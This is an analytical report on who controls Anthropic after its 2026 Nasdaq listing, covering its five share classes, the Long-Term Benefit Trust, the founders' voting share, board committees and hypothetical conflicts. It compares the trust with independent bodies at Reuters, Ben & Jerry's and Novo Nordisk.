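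Amodei gave the fullest reply to Anthropic's critics in October 2026, although he was defending the company as a whole rather than the trust. He argued that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety far outweighed the failings on Calvin's list. His examples included support for California's AI law, strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to the Mythos model. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei does not credit the trust with any of these decisions.

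## Anthropic as a listed company: the trust, the founders and the public shareholders

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public sale and a private one alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion. The new shareholders have almost no say over the company's directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven and a company owned by seven co-founders has enough votes to elect the other three.

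### Five classes of shares

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of common stock, two of which consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but only 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
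| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with no general vote | None |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Shareholders decide most matters by the general vote, including mergers and shareholder proposals. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to Class A holders that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

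Anthropic's suppliers hold Class N shares, which carry no vote in its elections. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the sale and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of Class N shares in the private sale. If one of them sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain a vote, but all Class A shares together still have 49.9% of the vote.

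Suppliers may still influence Anthropic through their contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic held back a profitable model, it might miss a revenue target and lose funding it had counted on. Zinner points out that such rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

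### The co-founders' share

A limited liability company called the Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Dina (2026) noted in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since it began, is not a member. Anthropic still considers it fair to call Mann a co-founder, but he has no say in how the LLC votes the share.

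The founders' 50.1% of the vote is fixed, so they keep their majority however many shares Anthropic issues and however many of their own they give away. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and has pledged to donate 80% of that stake. If they instead held the more common founders' shares with ten votes each, and donated shares then carried one vote each, the same donation would cut the group's share of the vote from about 53% to about 17%.

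Four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote their share. If there is no majority, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are against the proposal, 60% of the votes attached to the founders' share also count against it, and it fails by 60 to 40.

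Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has some extra influence when the founders are deadlocked. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei vote the shares of two charities. A block with 2% of the Class A votes normally makes up about 1% of the general vote, but in a deadlock it in effect counts for the full 2%.

The number of people in control could shrink over time. If five founders remain, three of them can direct the share, and if three remain, two can.

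### When the founders have gone

The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the Founder LLC. Dina reports that each founder can name successors in a confidential ranked list. As Lichtenberg describes the rule, it counts only the original seven, in which case successors could not keep the share in force indefinitely. But they could still matter before it lapsed, and the public would not know who they were.

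After the lapse, Class A shareholders will control the general vote for the first time. But the board will also become staggered, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. Large American companies have mostly abandoned such boards this century and now elect every director annually, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders.

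Companies used to adopt staggered boards to slow down hostile takeovers, because a buyer with most of the votes needed at least two annual meetings to replace most of the directors. At Anthropic, such a buyer could not win a board majority while the trust kept its four seats. The staggered board would add real protection only if the trust had lost its power. Anthropic seems to have prepared for the two safeguards to fail at different times.

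### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

The trust agreement, which Anthropic had kept private since 2023, is now public. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among the 33 exhibits that came with the prospectus on 26 October. Four days earlier, Bilanz had described the trust as opaque. That month, loops had called for the agreement's publication and guessed that the listing might bring it about. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but no exhibit named as the voting agreement that loops also wanted to see.

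The earlier thresholds for overruling the trust were based partly on preferred shares. The listed company has five share classes, none of them preferred, so the earlier thresholds do not show how the present rules work. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust "with the employees".

The share classes make this reading plausible. Class E, which the co-founders cannot hold, exists only for votes on a few matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls these matters "specified protections". Anthropic would have little reason to create such a class unless some changes needed the employees' agreement as well as the founders', and changes to the trust are an obvious candidate. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that altering the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

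Even so, "overrule" must have a fairly narrow meaning. The founders' share has no vote on the trust's four seats, so the founders cannot reverse the trust's choice of a director. They would also struggle to remove the Class T share's powers by amending the certificate. Under the Delaware Code, only the board can propose most amendments, and a class of shares votes separately on any amendment that would harm its rights. The trust elects most of the board and holds the only Class T share, so it could block the change at either stage. Founders and employees would therefore need a power already in the trust agreement or the certificate. That power might let them change the trust's rules, replace its trustees or end it.

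Much would depend on the required majority of employees, which the Reuters report does not give. If half the Class E votes were enough, four founders and half the staff could end the trust. If the threshold were 75%, just over a quarter of the staff could block that. In either case the founders could not act alone, and trustees who lost the staff's support could lose their powers.

The trust's rights have no expiry date. Anthropic has provided for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone who is not bound by the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a weak safeguard, because the new holder could choose directors who gave that purpose little weight, and only shareholders could sue them over it.

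### The board's committees

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, who once worked in Donald Trump's White House. Both hold seats that the trust is generally understood to fill. A dedicated committee gives safety a regular place on the board's agenda, which it lacked at Blue Bell and Boeing before their disasters. The European Union's code of practice suggests such a committee, among other arrangements.

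The committee has only two members, and by default under Delaware law both would have to attend a meeting and agree before it could decide anything. Neither has a background in AI research, so they will depend on managers or outside evaluators to interpret test results. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, includes two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano.

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a release. OpenAI's committee has that power in writing. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for such decisions to go to the board. The board can still overrule managers, but if managers can release a model without asking, the directors need to find out about a problem and call a meeting in time.

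The audit committee is the only committee that has to be fully independent even at a controlled company, although Nasdaq gives newly listed companies up to a year to complete it. Neither Amodei can be a member, because both are managers. Reuters did not name the committee's members. If the board is the same as in October, three members have to come from four directors: Narasimhan, Liddell, Reed Hastings and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders elected before the listing. At least two would then hold the trust's seats on the board.

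Nasdaq does not require an audit committee's charter to mention AI. This may matter less at Anthropic than at Alphabet, since another Anthropic committee has safety in its name. The audit committee would still be important if its charter let it send internal auditors to check the safety tests. Otherwise, Narasimhan and Liddell would have to judge the managers' reports without auditors of their own.

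Anthropic uses its status as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. This changes little for public shareholders, because the founders' share can elect three directors regardless of who nominates them.

Her seat matters more for the trust. Zinner reports that the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after giving this committee advance notice. A senior manager therefore learns who may join the body meant to hold managers to account, and she can object before the appointment but cannot veto it. Hastings, who holds one of the trust's seats, is the lead independent director. The person in that role usually runs the board's meetings without managers, where the other directors can discuss the Amodeis.

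### The trustees want to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in four weeks. The trustees read the report on the model's dangerous capabilities and decide that it needs three more months of testing, but managers disagree.

The trustees cannot order the delay. In the prospectus, Anthropic expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. The trustees can ask managers to wait and then take their case to the four directors who hold the trust's seats. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three and hold back the model. Shareholders do not vote on releases, so the founders' majority in the general vote does not affect this decision.

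If one of the four directors sides with managers, the trustees can remove that director and elect a replacement who agrees with them. The founders cannot vote on either step. But the replacement must agree to serve, read the evidence and attend a board meeting within four weeks. The trust has usually taken many months to fill a seat, so it would need to have a candidate ready beforehand.

Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval but does not identify who gives it. If the founders or managers do, the trust can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority. If the dissenting director holds the seat that needs approval, the trustees might not get a successor approved, and the seat could be left empty. The board would then split three to three, the motion to delay would fail, and managers could release the model.

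If the delay goes through, Anthropic can afford it. The company expects to net about $117 billion from the share sale, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing power, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. A long delay would be harder to afford, because its commitments total roughly $900 billion once later years are included. Shareholders could sue over how the directors balanced profit and public benefit, but they would probably lose if the directors had studied the evidence and had no conflict of interest.

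The staff could be a bigger obstacle than the courts. If the share price fell by a fifth on news of the delay, employees with shares would lose some of their savings, and some might threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. An employee who joins a competitor loses their Class E stock, but that stock gives them only a vote and has no monetary value. The trustees would have a better chance if they could explain the danger to the staff before the delay became public.

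### The founders turn against the trust

Now suppose the delay has let a competitor take several large customers, and five of the seven founders, enough to cast the Class F share's vote, want to end the trust's majority on the board.

They could start by trying to amend the certificate. As long as the trust's four directors all oppose the amendment, the board will not propose it, and the founders will not get to vote their 50.1%. If one of the four supports the amendment and the board proposes it, the trust can still vote against it as the holder of the Class T share.

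The bylaws are easier to change than the certificate, because shareholders can normally amend them without the board's agreement. The founders might pass a bylaw requiring five directors to agree before the board can hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive. The trust would keep all its seats, but its four directors would be one vote short. A bylaw cannot contradict the certificate, so the trust is protected only if the certificate prohibits such a bylaw or requires more votes than the founders have to change the bylaws.

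If Mowshowitz is right, the founders' best route is to win over the employees, who work for them, often admire them and may have lost money because of the delay. Employees might also hear much more of the founders' side, because the trustees have no comparable daily contact with them. But many people join Anthropic because they worry about the dangers of AI, and the founders would have to persuade them to weaken a safeguard against those dangers.

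Over two or three years, the founders might also persuade the trustees to prefer candidates who rarely interfere. Each trustee's term comes up for renewal every year, with no limit on renewals, and Daniela Amodei would learn of each proposed appointment in advance. Such a shift would need no vote of shareholders or employees, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover.

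### A bidder offers $130 a share

Suppose finally that a larger company offers $130 for each Anthropic share, about 46% above the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. The offer would total more than $2 trillion, and the bidder would probably have to pay mostly in its own stock. Each founder's holding would gain nearly $10 billion, while the trustees, who own no shares, would gain nothing.

A hostile bid could not succeed while the founders stayed united. Even if the bidder bought every Class A share, it would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors.

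The bidder would therefore have to propose a merger, which the board and then the shareholders must approve. The trust's four directors can reject it at the board, and the founders' share can defeat it in the shareholder vote. If the trust and the founders both wanted the merger, the public shareholders could not prevent it. If the founders were deadlocked, the Class A shareholders would decide the shareholder vote, and many of them would presumably vote for a 46% gain.

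The board could lawfully turn down the offer. Stavros Gadinis, who thought Twitter's directors were not free to reject Elon Musk's bid, told ABC News that public benefit status is meant for this situation. Anthropic's directors have to weigh the effect on the public as well as the price, and they could reasonably conclude that the bidder would drop safety tests or use the models for surveillance.

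The directors could also accept a merger offer, because public benefit status allows them to sell as well as to refuse. The choice would be theirs, and some of them may own shares that would be worth much more after a merger. The trustees could replace a director who seemed too eager to sell, but the five days' notice they were entitled to before the listing would leave them very little time to find someone new.

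After the founders' share lapses, the bidder could buy enough Class A shares to win the general vote and fill three board seats over several annual meetings. The trust would still elect the other four directors.

### What investors accepted

Lichtenberg writes that large investors have campaigned against unequal voting rights for years but keep buying shares in the technology companies that have them. He cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

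These results do not show that unequal votes make a company more profitable. Founders with a very promising business can demand more control, so companies with unequal votes may have been stronger to begin with. The data also come from companies whose founders mostly wanted to make money. The people who control Anthropic have said they might give up profit for safety, and investors have little experience pricing that possibility.

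Investors still bought the shares, and on 20 November the price closed 7% above the offer price. This suggests that buyers either trust the founders or expect conflicts between safety and profit to be rare. ABC News reports that shareholders generally dislike public benefit corporations because they shift power from shareholders to the board. Anthropic's Class A shareholders already had little power over the board, so its public benefit status took less power from them than it would have at other companies.

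### Would the commitment last?

In the podcast interview *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed the prospectus with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights and companies' duties to people other than shareholders. They considered what would make a commitment to safety last when it is "in stark tension with profit". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, described a similar problem to ABC News. She expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, and wonders whether American developers will loosen their safeguards if Chinese competitors offer models that answer anything.

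Anthropic's structure deals with one source of that pressure very well, because public investors cannot replace directors who accept a costly delay. It does much less about competition, which also affects the founders and the trust's directors. A company that loses its best customers to a less careful competitor has less money to train models, whoever elects its board.

Frazier sees the structure as one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also as "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees. He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The structure is also a gamble on the founders' character, because they hold most of the general vote and no outside body can take it from them. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), published in Fortune, makes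 the related argument that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

Critics who worry most about AI safety are less concerned that shareholders lose votes than about how the people in control will use theirs. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. He also thought that in the prospectus the company played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, and noted that it did not plan to slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Some of this may be normal caution in a document written for investors. But if Anthropic tells investors that it will rarely give up profit for safety, they will have more reason to complain when the trust asks it to.

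Anthropic has now addressed much of Loops' main complaint, which was secrecy. Outsiders can read the trust agreement and work out how the trust might end, but they still cannot see what the trustees ask managers or whether managers listen.

Anthropic argues in a prospectus passage quoted by Reuters that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also argues that it needs rules for changing the structure to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". When Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic described it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, independent of managers and investors. There is a good case for combining the founders' stewardship with the trust's oversight. The founders understand the technology far better than the trustees do, and they can protect the company from investors while the trust gains experience.

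However, the founders have a financial interest in the share price. At the closing price on 20 November, each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each of them more than $2 billion. Their pledge to give away 80% would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $430 million, with the causes they support bearing the rest. That is still a very large incentive, and Anthropic argued for the trust on the grounds that people with money at stake should not be the only ones who choose the board.

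## Reuters, Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk: older companies with an independent body beside the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023 and has had no known public clash with the company. Three other companies have had an independent body beside the ordinary board for much longer, and each body has faced at least one serious conflict. At the news agency Reuters, trustees hold a single share that can defeat a takeover. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board when Unilever bought it in 2000. At the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, a foundation holds most of the shareholder votes.

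### The Reuters Founders Share

In 1941, when wartime censorship was a threat, the owners of Reuters agreed on a set of Trust Principles. As summarised by the trustees' own company, Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), the principles are that no single interest or faction should dominate Reuters, nobody should interfere with its freedom from bias, and it should spend enough to remain a leading news business.

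The owners listed Reuters' shares in 1984, so anyone could try to buy control. They therefore issued one special share, the Founders Share, to a new company whose directors are the trustees. This share let the trustees veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution and limit every shareholder to 15%. A shareholder who went over the limit would lose the votes on the stake until Reuters' board had sold the excess. The trustees could not elect or remove Reuters' directors.

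Rupert Murdoch, a newspaper owner and non-executive director of Reuters, soon built up a stake above the 15% limit. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, who chaired the trustees in 2014, told the story second-hand in *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters journalist. In his account, Murdoch sold the excess after the trustees suggested it and warned that they would otherwise sell it themselves, perhaps at a worse price.

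The rule was easy to apply because it required checking only whether Murdoch owned more than 15%, not judging whether he would slant the news.

### Why the trustees let Thomson in

In 2007 the Canadian information company Thomson agreed to buy Reuters for $17.2 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, would own 53% of the combined business, more than three times the limit. The trustees could have blocked the deal, according to Newswatch's *Reuters trustees say sale won't hurt journalism* (2007), but they endorsed it on the day the companies confirmed it.

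Journalists' unions were furious about the merger. In Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007), they accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses through the trust's principles" by allowing it. They also asked why anyone should respect the other principles if the trustees would waive this one for the Thomson family. A young journalist in Beijing later asked Ellemann-Jensen much the same thing, and he called it "a damned good question".

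Ellemann-Jensen answered that the principles conflicted, because Reuters also had to keep up its leading position and no longer had the money to do so. At his first meeting as a trustee, he admired the Impressionist paintings on the board's floor in Fleet Street. By the next meeting the paintings were gone, and by the one after that Reuters had sold the building. He said the trustees could have refused Thomson, but Reuters would then have continued "down the drain". His predecessor, Pehr Gyllenhammar, told the Financial Times that "the future of Reuters takes precedence over the principles", according to The Baron's *The Trust Principles*.

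The trustees had a fair case, since a news agency that cannot pay its reporters has little independence to protect. But companies short of money are the most likely to attract a buyer, so trustees who accept a buyer for that reason may do so whenever their veto is needed. The Reuters trustees could refuse a buyer but had no money of their own to offer the company instead.

Thomson does not appear to have made the deep newsroom cuts that some had feared in the first ten years after it bought Reuters. About 2,400 people worked for the news wire and Reuters' other media businesses in 2007, and Reuters had about 2,500 journalists in 2018, though the two counts cover slightly different groups.

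### What they got in return

The trustees also won some promises from Woodbridge. A draft of the *Reuters Trust Principles Support Agreement* (2008) between the two sides sets out how they would settle a disagreement:

- Woodbridge tells the trustees how it plans to vote at least ten days before a shareholder meeting.
- If the trustees think the vote would breach the principles, their chairman and Woodbridge's president try to resolve the matter.
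- If they fail, an arbitration panel makes a binding decision.
- Until then, Woodbridge does not vote on the disputed matter and tries to have it postponed.

This gives the trustees some influence over a majority owner, but only on matters that go to a shareholder vote. Shareholders don't vote on most newsroom decisions, such as which bureau to close.

Woodbridge's exemption from the 15% limit lasts as long as the Thomson family controls Woodbridge. The trustees' company said in 2018 that its old rights would revive if Woodbridge's holding fell to 35% or below. That has become less likely, because the family would now have to sell about half of its shares. Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the holding at about 70% in March 2026.

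In 2018, Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business to funds managed by the investment firm Blackstone. The trustees supported the sale, the second big transaction they had approved, and the new agreements gave them a clearer and stronger right by requiring their consent to any sale of the Reuters news business. Four years earlier, Ellemann-Jensen could only say that he would recommend using the Founders Share to stop such a sale.

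The Reuters trustees have much less power over daily management. Ellemann-Jensen said that they lacked the powers to get "strong and tough" with managers, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014). The company has to consult them about appointing the editor-in-chief, but they have no veto. They had also debated for years whether Breakingviews, Reuters' opinion service, was compatible with freedom from bias, without reaching a conclusion.

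Reuters' process for choosing new trustees is more impressive. A nomination committee proposes candidates. Its members include two people appointed in consultation with the European Court of Human Rights, representatives of British and Australian press associations, and one representative of Thomson Reuters' board. Trustees serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors after hearing from the company, and the process includes no outsider who could object if the group were becoming too comfortable.

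### Ben & Jerry's: rights in a contract

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and sold it to Unilever in 2000. The merger agreement kept an independent board to look after the company's social mission. According to Fortune (2022), Ben & Jerry's said in a lawsuit that its founders had insisted on explicit language giving that board authority to protect the brand and its reputation. But Unilever owned the company, and the board's special powers came from its contract with Unilever.

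The arrangement broke down after Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would pull out of the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In response, Unilever arranged to sell the brand's rights in Israel to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling in the West Bank. In July 2022, Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale, and the two sides settled later that year.

In a second lawsuit, filed in 2024, the independent directors accused Unilever of blocking their statements on Gaza, suppressing planned criticism of Donald Trump and forcing out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. They also said Unilever had not paid $4.5 million it owed under the 2022 settlement, including $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

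Unilever then spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Within weeks Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on service on Ben & Jerry's independent board, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008, and two other directors. Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reports that three more had until 23 December to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge". By late January six of the eight directors had left. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

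Magnum said it wanted to "align principles and policies" across its business, according to FoodBev's *Ben & Jerry's board pushes back against Magnum's removal of chair and directors*. The Reuters trustees also have a nine-year limit, but Magnum applied its limit to years already served, and to directors who were suing Magnum's former parent.

### Who may go to court

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. His main reason was that, under the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).

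The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missing payments. If they win on eligibility, several of the removals could lose their basis. Castel also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever, so the directors can pursue their remaining claims despite the spin-off.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its foundation entirely. The directors have experience in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen said the company had added them improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

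The new directors may be willing to criticise Magnum, but they have seen what happened to the people they replaced. The foundation has had a similar warning. In July it said a funding cut had put its operations at risk, while Magnum insisted it was "firmly committed" to paying (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

Mittal sued for defamation in March 2026, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). Magnum has called her conduct "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports. Both companies want the court to dismiss her case. Cohen is pressing Magnum to sell the brand (Fortune, 2026), and his campaign was still under way on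 1 December, according to Brady's *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (2026).

The fight over the West Bank fits Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians who do too much, since Unilever sold the Israeli rights anyway. The events of 2025 and 2026 show the opposite danger, because after 25 years an owner could empty the board within two months by changing its eligibility rules.

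### Novo Nordisk: a foundation with the votes

Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Its controlling shareholder is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a non-profit that invests through Novo Holdings. The foundation controls 77% of the votes, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. It needs no special contract or veto, because it can win an ordinary shareholder vote on its own.

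It used that power in 2025, when Wegovy's sales were disappointing. The company replaced its chief executive that summer, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, began attending board meetings as an observer. The foundation and the board then disagreed about how much of the board to replace. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) quotes the board as saying that it had proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. The foundation wanted a "more extensive reconfiguration".

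The board knew it would lose a shareholder vote, so on 21 October it called a special meeting to elect new directors. Seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, said they would leave. Fortune (2025) reports that the five staying were Kasim Kutay, who heads Novo Holdings, and four directors elected by employees. Shareholders met 24 days later, on 14 November, and elected Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair, according to Novo Nordisk (2025).

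Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained from the vote on the new directors, and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against them. Neither could affect the result because the foundation controlled 77% of the votes. One candidate, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew shortly before the meeting. The foundation left the new board to find two more directors by the following March rather than replace him immediately.

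A critic who thinks a foundation should supervise a company from outside would find Sørensen a strange choice. He ran Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, and the list of candidates in the Deccan Herald marks him as not independent. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings but remained chair of the foundation. Novo Holdings described his new role as lasting "for a limited period of time". If the new board does badly, the foundation will have to judge its own chairman. OpenAI has a similar problem, because most of its foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

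The foundation knew the business, though, and had people ready to serve, whereas Anthropic's trust left one of its board seats empty for months in 2026.

### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Novo Nordisk is the best-known example of a company owned by an industrial foundation, a non-profit that owns a business. This form of ownership is common in northern Europe. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) explains that such a foundation has no owners or members, and that a founder who has given it a company cannot take the company back.

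Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of the research on these foundations. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with companies under other kinds of ownership. It found that foundations kept their companies for longer than other owners did, and that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often and carried less debt. An earlier summary of the research project, Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015), reports that foundation-owned companies survive five times longer than other companies. It also found that they do better in a crisis, and suggests that long-term planning and resistance to management fads are the reason.

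Founders choose which companies to give to foundations, perhaps because they have no heir, want to avoid a family quarrel or hope to lower their taxes, and they seldom give away a business that is about to fail. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, and 30 years later the founders of ten healthy survivors hand them to foundations. All ten lasted those 30 years without a foundation, while many of the other 990 closed early, so the ten would look unusually durable even if foundations had no effect. A fair test has to compare them with companies that were just as old and healthy at the time of the handover. Even that comparison could mislead, because the founders may have known something about their companies that the accounts do not show.

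Companies that survive longer also do not necessarily earn higher returns. A company with little debt is less likely to go bankrupt, but it may pass up investments that would have made its shareholders richer. A board that replaces managers less often may be patient, or it may be tolerating poor managers.

Nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped pay for the research. The original article did not disclose this, but *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) did. The business school also paid for part of the work. The foundations had an obvious interest in the results, though that does not make the findings wrong.

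### When the body owns almost nothing

Anthropic's trust holds a single share and has no claim on the profits. This makes it quite unlike an industrial foundation and closer to the Reuters trustees, although its powers are almost the opposite of theirs.

| Body | What it holds | Power over directors | Power over a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters trustees | One special share | None | Can defeat an unapproved bidder and refuse a sale of the news business |
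| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Rights in a merger agreement | Partly in dispute in court | Could not prevent the sale of the Israeli rights |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 77% of the votes and a large investment | Can elect everyone except the employees' directors | Can outvote all other shareholders |
| Anthropic's trust | One special share with no claim on profits | Elects four of seven | Only through the directors it elects |

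The main lesson from Novo Nordisk is that the power to elect directors works without a contested vote when everyone believes the holder will use it. Seven directors announced their departure more than three weeks before the vote. The foundation didn't need its wealth to achieve this, since its votes alone would have been enough to replace them. A trust could do much the same if it had a reputation for using its power and kept a list of people who had already agreed to serve as directors.

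The Novo Nordisk foundation's reason to act applies less well to a trust that owns no shares. When Wegovy's sales fell short, the foundation could see the problem in the value of its own shares. A trust without shares lacks this signal, and the dangers it is supposed to watch for may not show up in the share price until it is too late. It depends on test results and on people willing to tell it about them. OpenAI's foundation is more like Novo Nordisk's in this respect because it owns 26% of the company, but that stake also tempts it to care about the share price.

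Research on how long foundation-owned companies survive is a poor guide to Anthropic's trust. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* predicts that these foundations will be patient because their charters oblige them to keep the company and ensure its survival. But Anthropic's trust might have to support a decision that puts the company's future at risk, such as holding back its best model while a competitor sells a similar one. A foundation whose most important goal is to preserve the company would find that very hard to accept. Even if foundations make companies survive five times longer, that would not show whether they protect outsiders.

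Reuters is a more useful precedent, partly because its trustees gave way. Like them, Anthropic's trustees could face a choice between a principle and money they cannot supply. If Anthropic ran short of cash and a buyer offered to pay for both its computers and its safety research, the argument for accepting would be much like Ellemann-Jensen's. The trustees would be better placed if they had already decided which promises a buyer must make and who would enforce them. The Reuters trustees got binding arbitration, and later a veto over the sale of the part of the business they cared about most. Anthropic's trust has no such veto over a transfer of the company's models. The rules that applied before the company listed gave it only a right to be told in advance.

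Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position to enforce its rights than the Ben & Jerry's directors were. Its right to elect directors belongs to a share that it holds itself, so it should not need permission to sue in the company's name. Eligibility rules are a greater worry, because Delaware law allows a company's bylaws to set qualifications for directors. Anthropic's founders might use their majority of the general vote to pass a bylaw barring anyone who had worked for a competitor or an outside evaluator in the past five years. This would sound like an ordinary precaution against conflicts of interest, but it would exclude many of the people best able to judge whether a model is safe. Unless Anthropic's certificate forbids such a bylaw, the trust could lose much of its choice of directors without losing any of the seats it fills.
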